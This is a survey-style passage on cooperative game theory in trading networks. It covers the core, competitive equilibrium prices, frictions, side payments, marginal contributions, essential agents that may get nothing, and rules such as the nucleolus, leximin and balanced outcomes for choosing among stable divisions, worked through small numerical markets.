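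- The seller can make only one trade, but the buyer would value a second one at another 1. Equilibrium gives everything to the seller.

In the last case, the price of the unused trade must be at least 1, or the buyer would want it too. The seller would switch to that trade unless the other trade also had a price of at least 1. All three markets have the same coalition values and therefore the same core.

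Shapley and Shubik (1975), in *Competitive Outcomes in the Cores of Market Games*, prove that every game generated by a market with divisible goods, money and concave utility is also generated by a market whose equilibrium payoffs make up the entire core. These games include the game of every trading network with full substitutability.

Prices can bring about every core division in the market from their earlier paper that they call the direct market, where each agent owns one unit of its own time. A bundle z contains an amount zᵢ of each agent i's time. All traders have the same utility function u, where u(z) is the most a bundle's owner can earn by dividing it among coalitions. A coalition that gets a share γ of each member's time earns γ times its value.

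To show that a core division x is an equilibrium division, Shapley and Shubik use x itself as the list of prices, so that a unit of agent i's time costs xᵢ. For the best way of dividing a bundle among coalitions,

$$u(z) = \sum_C \gamma_C\, w(C) \;\le\; \sum_C \gamma_C\, x(C) = \sum_{i \in N} x_i z_i .$$

No bundle is worth more than it costs, so nobody can profit from buying time. The bundle of everyone's time earns w(N) and costs w(N), so it and any fraction of it break even. The traders can therefore divide the available time into fractions of this bundle, and each ends up with xᵢ, the money from selling its own time.

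In the division where the seller gets 4 for units worth 3 and 1, the buyer in the trading network would drop one unit and keep 3 of the 4 in value. The closest equivalent in the direct market, using half of each agent's time, earns only 2. The buyer's objection disappears because the game includes the value of each coalition's best set of trades but not the value of a smaller set. The theorem therefore does not imply that prices for the original trades could support every core division.

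Shapley and Shubik also show that for any core division x, some market with the same game has x as its only equilibrium payoff. They raise the value of the whole market by a small amount d and construct the direct market of this new game. They then cap the utility of each bundle at its cost under the prices x. The cap removes the extra d, so every coalition has its original value again. When all the available time is in use, the cap determines utility. A little more of agent i's time is then worth exactly xᵢ, so no other prices can be in equilibrium. A similar construction works for any closed convex part of the core.

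Shapley and Shubik conclude that the core is "a rather blunt solution concept", because converting a market into its game discards the goods and most of the information about preferences. So no rule that uses only coalition values can guarantee an equilibrium division in every market. They add that when there is no money, the equilibrium divisions of all markets with the same game together cover only part of the core, the "inner core".

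### Taxes and other frictions

The arguments so far assume that the seller receives everything the buyer pays. Suppose instead that the state takes 10 per cent of every price. Raising both prices in the supply chain by 1 now lowers D1's payoff, because D1 pays 1 more and receives only 0.9 more. Agents can no longer pass money along a chain of trades without losing some of it to the state.

Taxes can also take equilibria out of the core. Suppose a BMW dealer has a Lexus and a Lexus dealer has a BMW, and each would gain $1,000 from a swap, before payments. Neither can use a purchase or a sale alone. Without a tax, they swap in every equilibrium, because one dealer's payment is the other's receipt. Their gains therefore add up to $2,000 at any prices, and at least one of them wants to trade.

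With the tax, suppose both cars cost 5. Each dealer pays 5, receives 4.5 and gains 1 from the swap, for a net gain of 0.5, so the swap is an equilibrium. But if both cars cost 12, each dealer would pay 12, receive 10.8 and lose 0.2 overall by swapping, so not trading is also an equilibrium. Both dealers would be better off if they agreed on lower prices and swapped. The equilibrium without trade is therefore neither efficient nor stable, and it is not in the core.

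Fleiner and colleagues prove that with such frictions, equilibria still correspond to trail stability, a weaker form of stability that considers only objections that develop one offer at a time. A firm that receives an offer to buy can accept it or make an offer to sell to someone else, and vice versa. In the swap, neither dealer would begin such a sequence, because a single purchase or sale is of no use to it. Under full substitutability and mild regularity conditions, every stable outcome still extends to an equilibrium, but an equilibrium need not be stable. According to *Trading Networks with Bilateral Contracts* (2015), there may be no stable outcome.

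Only costs that vary with the price cause this problem, because a fixed fee for each car can be included in the dealers' valuations. The problem also doesn't arise merely because an extra dollar is worth less to a rich agent than to a poor one. In Schlegel's *The Structure of Equilibria in Trading Networks with Frictions*, an agent's utility without frictions may depend in any increasing way on the total money it receives, but with frictions it also depends on which trades the money comes from.

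Fleiner and colleagues show that without frictions, equilibria are in the core even if utility is not linear in money. Suppose a coalition could make all its members better off with some set of internal trades. Each member could have made its part of those trades at the equilibrium prices but did not prefer to, so the coalition's prices must leave each member with more money than the equilibrium prices would for the same trades. This is impossible, because the members' net receipts add up to 0 at any prices. With a tax, it becomes possible, since lower prices reduce the amount that goes to the state.

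Some properties of equilibria still hold when there are frictions. Schlegel proves that, under full substitutability and a further condition on how the number of trades a firm wants responds to prices, the difference between a firm's sales and purchases is the same in every equilibrium. In the swap, this difference is 0 whether or not the dealers trade. The equilibrium prices also form a lattice, which means that, given any two equilibria, taking the higher price for each trade gives the prices of another equilibrium, and so does taking the lower price for each trade.

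### Side payments within groups

The law or the difficulty of coordinating sometimes prevents only some agents from paying each other. For example, competition law may forbid payments among sellers but let buyers share costs. In *Stability in Combinatorial Markets with Side Payments*, Grosz and Vanoli (2026) analyse markets for bundles of goods in which agents are divided into blocks and can make side payments only within their own block. A coalition's objection succeeds if it raises the total payoff of the coalition's members in every block they come from. Putting all agents in one block gives the ordinary core, and putting each agent in a separate block rules out side payments.

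The effect of these restrictions depends on how freely prices can vary. Suppose a seller has two identical units at no cost, and two buyers, who value a unit at 3 and 1, want one each. If the seller can charge different prices, it can get the whole surplus of 4 by charging 3 and 1. If both buyers must pay the same price, selling both units brings in at most 2, so the seller does better by selling one unit for 3. Without side payments, no coalition can improve on this outcome for all its members, although selling the second unit would add 1 to the total surplus.

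Side payments between the buyers remove this inefficiency. At a common price of 1.9, the first buyer gains 1.1 and the second loses 0.9. If the first pays the second 1, each buyer ends with 0.1 and the seller gets 3.8, so all three are better off than when only one unit sells. Grosz and Vanoli give further examples in which the total welfare of stable outcomes depends on which side payments are permitted.

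They prove that these differences disappear when each buyer-seller pair can agree on its own prices. The stable payoffs are then the same whatever side payments the rules allow. If buyers can pay one another and sellers can pay one another, the more restrictive pricing rules they study, including a common price for each item, also give these payoffs. A trading network has a separate price for every trade, so banning side payments does not change its core.

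## How much can one agent get?

Prices can bring about every core division, but the core itself limits what each agent can get. No agent gets more than it adds to the market. As the proof that the core is bounded showed, subtracting what everyone else must get from w(N) leaves agent i with at most

$$x_i \;\le\; w(N) - w(N \setminus \{i\}).$$

The right-hand side is the agent's marginal contribution, the amount by which the surplus would fall if the agent left. In the supply chain, this upper bound is 7 for P, 7 for B, 2 for D1 and 0 for D2.

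The same subtraction gives a ceiling for any group S:

$$x(S) \;\le\; w(N) - w(N \setminus S).$$

*A many-to-one job market* notes that these ceilings, together with efficiency, completely describe the core. Given efficiency, a group's ceiling is equivalent to the coalition constraint for everyone outside the group.

A group's ceiling can be much higher or lower than the sum of its members' ceilings. The two dealers contribute 2 and 0 separately but 7 together, because P and B cannot trade without a dealer. If the dealers merged, the core would allow the new firm to take the entire surplus. P and B each contribute 7 separately but also only 7 together, because losing either one already stops all trade.

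The ceilings also give a quick test for an empty core. If they add up to less than w(N), no division can hand out the whole surplus without exceeding one of them. In the market with a builder, a farmer and two plots of land, the surplus is 1. It would fall to ¾ without the builder or without either plot's owner, and would stay at 1 without the farmer. The ceilings are therefore ¼, ¼, ¼ and 0, which add up to ¾, so the core is empty. The core can also be empty when the ceilings add up to w(N) or more. If the ring of three traders shares a market with an unrelated pair whose trade is worth 10, the ceilings add up to 20 and the surplus is 12, but the ring still has no stable division.

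### Competition between dealers

The most D1 can get depends on how good a substitute D2 is. If D2's handling cost is h, the route through D2 yields 10 − 2 − h = 8 − h. When h is between 1 and 8, D1 can get at most 7 − (8 − h) = h − 1, its cost advantage over D2.

| D2's handling cost | Surplus | Most D1 can get | Most D2 can get | Least P and B get together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
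| 3 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 7 |

As D2's cost falls from 3 to 1, the surplus stays at 7 and D2 still earns nothing. But each reduction of 1 lowers D1's ceiling by 1 and guarantees P and B together 1 more, so P and B would have a reason to pay for the improvement. D2 would not, unless its cost could fall below D1's. If D1 lowers its own cost by 1, the surplus rises by 1 while the surplus without D1 stays the same, so D1's ceiling also rises by 1.

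Business researchers call an agent's marginal contribution its "added value". In *Value-Based Business Strategy*, Brandenburger and Stuart show that under certain conditions a firm's added value is an upper bound on the value it can capture. They conclude that a firm needs an asymmetry with other firms to have added value, and identify four kinds of strategy that create one. D1's asymmetry is its lower cost. A dealer with an identical rival has no added value, even if the market needs dealers.

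According to *Estimating Value Creation from Revealed Preferences*, researchers have applied this framework to markets for inputs, product markets, incentive contracts and networks. But standard empirical methods cannot estimate the parameters of the underlying models, so earlier studies used proxies for added value. One difficulty is that nobody observes w(N∖{i}), the surplus of the market without firm i.

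When a good passes through several intermediaries, they and the buyer may face a single limit on their combined payoff. Ghosh, Kale and colleagues (2018), in *Bargaining for Revenue Shares on Tree Trading Networks*, study a seller with one item who reaches each buyer through a separate chain of intermediaries, as in some markets for online advertising. Suppose one dealer leads to a buyer who values the item at 7, another leads to a buyer who values it at 5, and there are no handling costs. Without the first dealer and buyer, the others could still earn 5, so that dealer and buyer can get at most 2 in total.

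Ghosh and colleagues propose that each neighbouring pair on the route bargain until both gain equally from dealing with each other. They prove that this rule always leads to exactly one division, which is in the core. In this example, the first dealer and its buyer get ⅔ each and the seller gets 5⅔. Without the rival branch, all three would get 2⅓.

### Agents the market can do without

Finster and colleagues call an agent essential if it trades in every efficient allocation, and inessential otherwise. They prove that an inessential agent gets 0 in every core outcome.

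The ceiling gives a short proof that an inessential agent gets 0 in the core. If agent i is inessential, some efficient allocation involves only trades between other agents, who can therefore create the whole surplus without i. Hence w(N∖{i}) = w(N), and agent i's ceiling is 0. Since no agent gets less than 0 in the core, agent i gets exactly 0.

Finster and colleagues instead use their result that prices can bring about any core division with any efficient allocation. They choose an efficient allocation in which the agent does not trade, so it neither pays nor receives anything. Their proof assumes full substitutability, but the argument from the ceiling works for any preferences. Conversely, if an agent's marginal contribution is zero, the others have an efficient allocation without it, so the agent is inessential. An agent is therefore essential exactly when its marginal contribution is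 positive.

An inessential agent may still take part in trades. If both dealers have a handling cost of 1, D1 may handle the good, but it gets 0 because D2 could do the same job. An inessential agent may also add value to a smaller coalition. In the original supply chain, D2 adds 5 to the coalition of P and B, but it gets nothing for this in the core.

In the assignment game, an inessential agent cannot attract a partner by offering it almost all the profit from a new deal. Vazirani (2022) explains why in *New Characterizations of Core Imputations of Matching and b-Matching Games*. If one agent gets 0, the core constraint for the pair already gives the other at least the full gain from their trade. The same holds for D2, which could offer P and B at most 5 between them, and they already get at least that much in the core.

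A market with a positive surplus and a non-empty core therefore has at least one essential agent, because somebody must receive the surplus. In the ring of three traders, any two can create the surplus of 2 without the third, so all three are inessential. A core division would have to give each of them 0, which again shows that the core is empty.

The theorem extends a family of results known as "lone wolf" theorems. McVitie and Wilson proved the first one in 1970 for one-to-one matching without payments. They showed that an agent who has no partner in one stable matching has no partner in any of them. In markets with prices, an agent that makes no trade in one competitive equilibrium gets 0 in every competitive equilibrium, even if it trades in some of them. This is because any equilibrium prices support every efficient allocation, including one in which the agent does not trade, so not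 trading is among its best choices at those prices.

Equilibrium payoffs are always in the core, so the result of Finster and colleagues implies the one for competitive equilibria. It also covers core divisions that no equilibrium prices support. The ceiling extends the conclusion to markets that have a core but no equilibrium, and to near ties. For example, if D2's handling cost is 1.1, D1 is essential but can get at most 0.1.

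All of this depends on utility being linear in money. Otherwise, an agent can be idle in one equilibrium and make a profit in another. Suppose a builder can build either a luxury house or a simple one for a single buyer, and a different dealer handles each type at no cost. The luxury house costs 60 more to build. The buyer would pay 70 more for it when house prices are low, but only 50 more when they are high. In an equilibrium with low prices, the builder sells the luxury house, and the luxury dealer can keep up to 10 while the simple-house dealer is idle. In an equilibrium with high prices, the builder sells the simple house, and the simple-house dealer can keep up to 10 while the luxury dealer is idle.

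### A needed agent that gets nothing

Finster and colleagues also show that an essential agent can get 0 in every core outcome. This can happen in a market with two sellers and two buyers. Seller A has two units and seller C has one, and neither has any costs. Each buyer values one unit at 1 and has no use for a second.

The surplus is 2. A trades in every efficient allocation, because C can serve only one buyer. Without A the surplus would fall to 1, so A's marginal contribution is 1. But the core constraints leave A with nothing:

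- A and the two buyers can earn 2 without C, so C gets 0.
- C and either buyer can earn 1 together. Since C gets 0, each buyer must get at least 1.
- The buyers therefore get the whole surplus of 2, and A gets 0.

The cause is that there are three units for only two buyers, so one stays unsold. If A charges a buyer ½, that buyer can turn to C, who would otherwise sell nothing and would accept any positive price. Although C can serve only one buyer, its unit gives each of them an alternative to A. But C's unit enters A's marginal contribution only once, because C would serve just one of the buyers if A left.

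Changing the number of units shows how much depends on the spare one.

| A's units | C's units | A's marginal contribution | A's payoff in the core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 to 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A would be better off with less to sell. If A lost one of its units while C kept one, A's marginal contribution would still be 1, but it could now get as much as 1 in the core. If C had nothing to sell, the two buyers would compete for A's only unit and A would get the full gain of 1.

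Suppose C's unit costs c to supply, where c is between 0 and 1. A buyer can get at most 1 − c by dealing with C, so A can earn up to c from each buyer, or 2c in total. A's marginal contribution is 1 + c. At c = ½, for example, A contributes 1½ but can get at most 1. The gap shrinks steadily as c rises and closes only at c = 1, when C is no longer a useful alternative.

In Finster and colleagues' example, two sellers and two buyers can create a surplus of 15. Each seller can trade with each buyer, and all four agents are essential.

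| Agent | Surplus without it | Marginal contribution | Core payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller 1 | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| Seller 2 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Buyer 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Buyer 2 | 14 | 1 | 0 |

Seller 1 and buyer 1 could earn 8 by themselves, which is the sum of their ceilings, so each must get its full marginal contribution. Seller 2 and buyer 1 could earn 12, so seller 2 must get its full marginal contribution too. These three payoffs total 15 and leave nothing for buyer 2, whose marginal contribution is 1.

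### Agents with a single trade

This cannot happen in the assignment game, where each agent makes at most one trade. Gabrielle Demange and Herman Leonard proved in the early 1980s that an agent's best core payoff there equals its marginal contribution. There is a core division in which all buyers get their best core payoffs at once, and likewise one for all sellers.

In the market with two buyers and two sellers whose possible gains are 6, 5, 2 and 4, the surplus is 10. It would fall to 4 without buyer 1 and to 6 without buyer 2, so the buyers contribute 6 and 4. These are their payoffs at the corner of the core that is best for the buyers.

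To see why this holds in general, take the core division that is best for buyers and a buyer j who trades. Mark j's seller, then mark every other buyer whose payoff, added to that seller's, equals the gain from a trade between the two. Mark those buyers' own sellers, and continue this way. If every marked seller had a positive payoff and every marked buyer had a seller, the marked sellers could each give a small amount to their buyers without breaking any constraint. But the division is already the best one for buyers, so some chain of marks must end at a seller with a payoff of 0 or a buyer who does not trade.

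If we remove j, each seller on that chain can trade with the next buyer instead. Each new pair gains the sum of its two members' core payoffs. Any seller left without a partner at the end of the chain already had a payoff of 0. The other agents can therefore earn their entire core payoff without j, so j was getting its full marginal contribution.

Every essential agent in an assignment game thus gets something in at least one core division. Vazirani proves this directly with linear programming, using the example of a tennis club that forms mixed-doubles teams and shares their earnings. The players' payoffs are the dual variables of the programme that chooses the best teams. By a standard property of linear programmes, a player can have a positive payoff only if they play in every best choice of teams, and every such player has a positive payoff in some dual solution. Vazirani (2024) points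 out in *Equitable Core Imputations via a New Adaptation of The Primal-Dual Framework* that averaging these solutions gives a single core division that pays every essential player.

Vazirani also finds that a buyer and a seller together get more in some core division than they could gain by trading with each other if and only if no efficient allocation matches them. In the market with gains of 6, 5, 2 and 4, buyer 2 and seller 1 could gain 2 by trading with each other. In the core division that gives the buyers 3 and 2, buyer 2 and seller 1 get 2 + 3 = 5, because each has a better partner.

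When agents can make several trades, some core divisions do not solve the dual programme, so this proof does not apply. In the two-seller market, if A's two units belonged to separate sellers, the market would be an assignment game with three sellers and two buyers, and each seller would be inessential and get 0. Owning both units makes A essential, because A could withdraw them at once. But A would earn nothing by doing so, and the core constraints depend only on what each coalition can earn.

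### Is zero pay an objection to the core?

Finster and colleagues see a conflict between stability and fairness. They argue that an essential agent that gains nothing has no incentive to take part, and that the surplus falls if it stays away.

As a standard of fairness, the core requires only that no group gets less than it could earn alone, and a payoff of 0 for A meets that requirement. Valuations already include costs, so A's costs are covered and A is exactly as well off as if it had not traded. But the buyers receive everything that A's presence adds, so anyone who thinks that needed agents deserve a share must add another principle. In this market the core has only one point, so no rule for choosing within the core could give A more.

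Finster and colleagues mention one way to give every agent a positive payoff. The state taxes each agent's utility at a fixed rate and shares the revenue equally, which leaves the original equilibrium in place. With a rate of 20 per cent in the two-seller market, A and C would get 0.1 each and the buyers 0.9 each. This division is outside the core because A and the buyers would get 1.9 in total but could earn 2 without C. The scheme therefore works only if a coalition cannot escape the tax by trading on its own.

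The incentive problem is worse if A must pay to take part. Suppose bringing its goods to market costs A 0.1. If A must pay before bargaining begins, it can foresee a loss, because bargaining will earn it nothing, and it will stay out of the market. If A pays only when it trades, the surplus is 1.9. C must still get 0, because A and the buyers can earn 1.9 without it, and each buyer must still get at least 1. The buyers would then need 2 in total, which is more than the surplus, so even this small fixed cost leaves the core empty.

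Experiments can partly answer whether zero pay is a good prediction. Yan and Friedman (2008), in *An Experiment on the Core*, consider markets in which every buyer wants one unit and every seller has one. If sellers outnumber buyers, even by one, the core gives the entire surplus to the buyers. Critics find this sensitivity implausible and expect the sellers to collude. Yan, Friedman and Munro (2016), in *An experiment on a core controversy*, tested the example in the laboratory under several sets of trading rules. They found that successful collusion was relatively infrequent and became rarer over time.

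This result supports the prediction of zero pay for inessential agents, but it provides little evidence about A. When every seller has one unit and there are too many sellers, each seller is inessential and they can raise the price only by acting together, whereas A can remove the spare unit alone.

The game theorist Michael Maschler doubted that agents whom others need would accept nothing. Apartsin and Holzman (2003), in *The core and the bargaining set in glove-market games*, report his argument about a market in which two traders own two left-hand gloves each, three traders own one right-hand glove each, and a pair is worth 1. There are four left-hand gloves for three right-hand ones, so the core gives 1 to each owner of a right-hand glove and nothing to the other two traders. But the surplus would fall from 3 to 2 if either of those two left. Maschler argued that they are unlikely to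 settle for zero, because there are too many left-hand gloves but not too many traders who own them.

*A many-to-one job market* analyses the same game as a labour market with three workers and two firms that have two vacancies each. The bargaining set, which requires that every objection have an answer, allows each firm any payoff from 0 to 1½. Suppose the firms get 1 each and the workers ⅓ each. A worker can threaten to leave the first firm out by joining the second firm and one other worker, since these three could earn 2 and now get only 1⅔. The first firm can answer by joining the two workers who did not make the threat. This group also has ⅓ to gain, so it can match any offer to the worker whom both groups need.

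This market also shows that agents can lose by uniting. The three workers get 3 in total in every core outcome when they bargain separately, but if they form a union that bargains as a single agent, the union's core payoff can be anything from 1 to 3.

Maschler's argument for the bargaining set does not help A, although A is also needed. *A many-to-one job market* cites a theorem that the bargaining set equals the core in any game with a non-empty core and at most four agents. If A had a positive payoff and C had none, C could offer one buyer slightly more than that buyer was getting. A could not match the offer without lowering its own payoff or the other buyer's.

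A's best response is to reduce its supply before the bargaining starts. If it can destroy one unit or credibly commit to selling only one, the market has two units for two buyers and A can get up to 1. The core of the original market excludes this possibility because it is defined for a fixed supply of three units. A payoff of zero is therefore a doubtful prediction wherever a needed seller can limit its supply in advance, and a more reasonable one where the goods are already on the market and visible to everyone.

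## Which stable division should be chosen?

Sometimes the core fixes every payoff, as in the market where seller A gets nothing. More often it leaves a wide choice, and some of the divisions it allows are very unequal. Rong and Tang (2026), in *Credible Nash Bargaining Solution for Bilateral Trading Networks*, give a small example. Buyer 1, seller 2, buyer 3 and seller 4 stand in a line. Each can trade once, and only with a neighbour, so there are three possible trades. Each is worth 1. The efficient allocation pairs 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, for a surplus of 2, and the core consists of the non-negative payoffs with

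$$x_1 + x_2 = 1, \qquad x_3 + x_4 = 1, \qquad x_2 + x_3 \ge 1 .$$

Payoffs of (0, 1, 0, 1), which give everything to the sellers, and (1, 0, 1, 0), which give everything to the buyers, both meet these conditions. No group has a reason to leave either division, so choosing between them requires a further principle. The rules that game theorists have proposed differ mainly in what they are meant to equalise.

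### The nucleolus

A coalition's excess is the amount by which its members' payoffs exceed what they could earn on their own, x(C) − w(C). A coalition with a small excess would lose little by leaving. The nucleolus, which David Schmeidler introduced in 1969, is the division that makes the smallest excess as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. Every trading network has exactly one nucleolus, and it lies in the core whenever the core is non-empty.

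In the supply chain, D2 alone and the coalition of P, D1 and B each have an excess of 0 everywhere in the core. If D1 gets d, its own excess is d, while P, D2 and B together have an excess of 7 − d − 5 = 2 − d. The smaller of the two is largest at d = 1. P and B then have 6 to share, and the same reasoning gives them 3 each. The nucleolus is therefore (3, 1, 3, 0) in the order P, D1, B, D2. Prices of 5 and 7 produce this division and give D1 a margin of 2, halfway between the two dealers' handling costs.

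On the line of four, the nucleolus is (⅓, ⅔, ⅔, ⅓). The two agents in the middle get more because each has a second possible partner.

*The cooperative game theory foundations of network bargaining games* (Bateni, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2010) recommends the nucleolus because it is unique, treats agents in identical positions alike and has support from laboratory experiments. The paper's example has two buyers and two sellers who can each trade once, with all four possible trades worth 1. In the core, each buyer gets the same amount x, which can be anything between 0 and 1, and each seller gets 1 − x. The nucleolus gives everyone ½, which is also what the experiments found. But any rule that treats identical agents alike predicts ½ here, so this finding is better evidence for symmetry than for the nucleolus.

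Vazirani objects that the nucleolus ignores the size of coalitions. An excess of 1 counts the same whether two agents share it or half the market does. The rule also gives single agents no more weight than larger coalitions, so it is not designed to equalize payoffs.

### Raising the lowest payoff or lowering the highest

Leximin chooses the core division whose lowest payoff is as high as possible. If several divisions tie, it compares their second-lowest payoffs, and so on. Leximax makes the highest payoff as low as possible, then the second highest, and so on.

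Finster and colleagues compute the leximin division by raising the minimum payoff for all agents until some agent can get no more, fixing that agent's payoff, and repeating with the others. In the supply chain, the minimum first stops at 0, the most D2 can get. It then rises to 2, the most D1 can get, and P and B split the remaining 5 equally, which gives (2½, 2, 2½, 0). Leximax gives the same division because P and B must get at least 5 together, so one of them must get at least 2½. On the line of four, both rules give everyone ½.

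Leximin pays D1 twice as much as the nucleolus does, but it leaves P, D2 and B with a total of 5, exactly what they could earn together without D1. If D2's handling cost were 2.9 instead of 3, these three would gain by leaving. Under the nucleolus, they would gain by leaving only if D2's cost fell below 2.

The leximin division is unique if the core is non-empty. Suppose two different core divisions x and y were both leximin. Their payoffs, sorted from lowest to highest, would form the same list. Let z be the average of x and y, which is in the core because the core is convex. Among the agents whose payoffs differ between x and y, let m be the lowest payoff that any of them gets in either division. In z, each of these agents gets more than the lower of its two payoffs, and therefore more than m. Every other agent gets the same payoff in all three divisions. The sorted list for z therefore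 has the same entries below m as the list for x and y, but fewer entries equal to m. So z ranks higher than x and y, which contradicts the assumption that they were leximin. The same proof works for leximax with high and low exchanged.

Vazirani proposes these two rules for the assignment game, where earlier efficient algorithms found only the corners of the core that favour all buyers or all sellers. In Vazirani's view, a rule should equalise individual payoffs as far as the core allows, favour neither side, and have an efficient algorithm that uses the structure of the problem. Vazirani compares four rules in a market where buyer 1 and seller 1 gain 70 by trading, buyer 2 and seller 2 gain 100, and buyer 1 and seller 2 could gain 110. The Nash welfare rule in the table picks the core division with the highest product of payoffs.

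| Rule | Buyer 1 | Buyer 2 | Seller 1 | Seller 2 | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin | 40 | 30 | 30 | 70 | 40 |
| Leximax | 55 | 45 | 15 | 55 | 40 |
| Nash welfare | 43.5 | 33.5 | 26.5 | 66.5 | 40 |
| Nucleolus | 50 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 60 |

The nucleolus is the least equal by this measure. Nash welfare does as well as leximin and leximax, but its exact payoffs are irrational, which rules out the kind of algorithm Vazirani wants. The example does not settle the choice between leximin and leximax, which matters a good deal to seller 1. Finster and colleagues also consider the core division with the smallest variance, which in this example lies exactly halfway between leximin and leximax.

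*Equitable Core Imputations for Max-Flow, MST and b-Matching Games* (Gangam, Garg and colleagues, 2024) extends both rules to three other games. In the first, agents own pipes between a source and a sink and share the profit from the flow. If n pipes of equal capacity form a single path, the core includes divisions that give any one owner all the profit, while an equal split gives each owner 1/n. In the second, agents share the cost of the cheapest network that connects them to a common root. The third is a market where buyers and sellers can each make several trades.

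Finding the leximin or leximax division of the whole core is intractable in the pipe and network games, so Gangam and colleagues search only the Owen set. This set contains the core divisions that come from optimal solutions to a dual linear programme. Restricting the search to it can remove the equality that the two rules were meant to provide. In the market where a seller has a unit to spare, the leximin division of the core is ½ each. But spare capacity has a price of 0 in the dual programme, so the Owen set contains only the equilibrium division, which gives the buyer everything.

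### When one division is the most equal by every measure

One division Lorenz dominates another with the same total if, for every k, its k lowest payoffs add up to at least as much as the other's k lowest. A core division that Lorenz dominates every other core division is both leximin and leximax and has the smallest variance, so there is no need to choose among these rules.

Such a division does not always exist. In an example by Finster and colleagues, two sellers and two buyers share a surplus of 33. The leximin payoffs are 11.5 and 6.5 for the sellers and 8.5 and 6.5 for the buyers. The leximax payoffs are 11 and 6 for the sellers and 9 and 7 for the buyers. The poorest agent gets more under leximin (6.5 against 6), but the three poorest together get more under leximax (22 against 21.5).

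A Lorenz-dominant division exists whenever the core constraints amount to a floor and a ceiling for each agent's payoff. It gives every agent the same amount t, except that an agent with a ceiling below t gets its ceiling and an agent with a floor above t gets its floor. The amount t is set so that the payoffs add up to the surplus. Any agent that gets less in another core division had at most t, because an agent at a floor above t cannot get less. Any agent that gets more had at least t, because an agent at a ceiling below t cannot get more. Moving to the other division therefore takes money from agents with at most t and gives it to agents with at least t, which never helps the poorest.

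The core of the supply chain has this form, with ceilings of 0 for D2 and 2 for D1, and the common amount is t = 2½. Finster and colleagues prove more generally that leximin, leximax and minimum variance coincide in any market with a non-empty core and at most three essential agents. This holds because inessential agents get 0, and among three agents each coalition constraint is either a floor for one agent or a ceiling for the agent left out.

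Maniyar (2026), in *Fair Combinatorial Auctions*, finds the same structure in auctions where one seller offers several goods and buyers bid for bundles. The condition is that buyers are substitutes for one another: removing a group of buyers lowers the surplus by at least as much as the sum of their individual marginal contributions mᵢ. Suppose each buyer gets at most its own marginal contribution. For any coalition C that includes the seller, the buyers outside C then get at most w(N) − w(C) in total, so C gets at least w(C). The individual ceilings therefore imply all the other constraints. The seller gets σ and each buyer gets the smaller of σ and mᵢ, where

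$$\sigma + \sum_{i} \min\{\sigma, m_i\} = w(N).$$

In one of Maniyar's examples, good a is worth 60 to buyer 1, and good b is worth 40 to buyer 2 and 30 to buyer 3. The surplus is 100, and the buyers' marginal contributions are 60, 10 and 0. The seller and buyer 1 get 45 each, buyer 2 gets 10 and buyer 3 gets nothing. The seller never gets less than any buyer, because only the total surplus limits its payoff.

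The standard way to sell such goods, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, gives each buyer its full marginal contribution and leaves the seller the rest, which can be nothing. Maniyar cites one stage of a United States spectrum auction in 2016–17, in which T-Mobile and U.S. Cellular bid $12.2 million for blocks in an area of Illinois and Wisconsin and paid $0. Dish Network had bid about $237,000 for a block that U.S. Cellular got for free, so the seller and Dish could both have gained from a side deal. Even a stable outcome would have required payments of only about that amount.

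A more equal division conflicts with truthful bidding. Suppose a seller has three identical licences and two buyers want one each, at values of 10 and 8. The standard auction charges nothing, while Maniyar's rule gives the seller and each buyer 6. But the first buyer could then claim a value of only 1, still get a licence and pay nothing, which would raise its gain from 6 to 10. Under broad conditions, the standard auction is the only efficient auction that produces stable outcomes and always makes honest bidding a buyer's best strategy. Maniyar therefore assumes that everyone knows the valuations and constructs a bargaining game in which the seller proposes divisions and a buyer who refuses leaves with a set payment. Every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the Lorenz-dominant division.

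### Bargaining between partners

Other rules begin with the bargain between two agents who trade. In John Nash's solution, each gets what it could get if the talks failed, called its outside option, and the two split the rest equally. In a network, an agent's outside option is the most it could keep after winning over another agent at that agent's current payoff, so it depends on what everyone else gets. A stable outcome is balanced if every pair of partners splits its gain in this way.

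On the line of four, buyer 1 has no other possible partner, so its outside option is 0. Seller 2 could trade with buyer 3 instead, give it x₃, and keep 1 − x₃. This leaves x₃ for buyer 1 and seller 2 to split equally, so x₁ = x₃/2. By the same argument, x₄ = x₂/2. The only solution is (⅓, ⅔, ⅔, ⅓), which is also the nucleolus.

Rochford proposed this rule for the assignment game in 1984, and Kleinberg and Tardos later studied it in networks without separate sides for buyers and sellers. *Network Bargaining* (Könemann, Larson and Steiner, 2012) restates Kleinberg and Tardos's result for networks where each agent makes at most one deal and every deal is worth 1. A balanced outcome exists exactly when a stable one does, which is exactly when no two inessential agents can trade with each other. The ring of three traders fails this condition.

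Bateni and colleagues connect balanced outcomes to an older idea, the prekernel. Agent i's strength against agent j is the highest value of w(C) − x(C) among coalitions that include i and exclude j. The prekernel contains the divisions at which every two agents are equally strong against each other. If each agent on one side of the market can make only one contract, the balanced outcomes are exactly the core divisions in the prekernel.

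The prekernel also applies to the supply chain, where no pair of agents creates any value. At (3, 1, 3, 0), P's best coalition without D1 is the one with D2 and B, which could earn 5 on its own but receives 6 in this division. P's strength against D1 is therefore −1. D1 can earn nothing without P and would lose its payoff of 1, so its strength against P is also −1. This is the only core division in which the two strengths are equal for every pair. The nucleolus always belongs to the prekernel in these games, but the prekernel may contain other divisions too. For example, when two buyers and two sellers can make any of four trades, each worth 1, every core division is in the prekernel.

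Rong and Tang argue that balanced outcomes can rest on empty threats. On the line, seller 2 gets ⅔ by threatening to trade with buyer 3 and keep ⅓. But if seller 2 stopped trading with buyer 1, it would have to compete with seller 4 for buyer 3, who would then get the whole gain, so the threat is worth 0. Rong and Tang call two agents' outside options credible if the agents would get these payoffs together in some stable outcome of the market without the trade between them. Buyer 1 and seller 2 both have credible outside options of 0, so they split their gain equally. The same holds for the other pair, so everyone gets ½.

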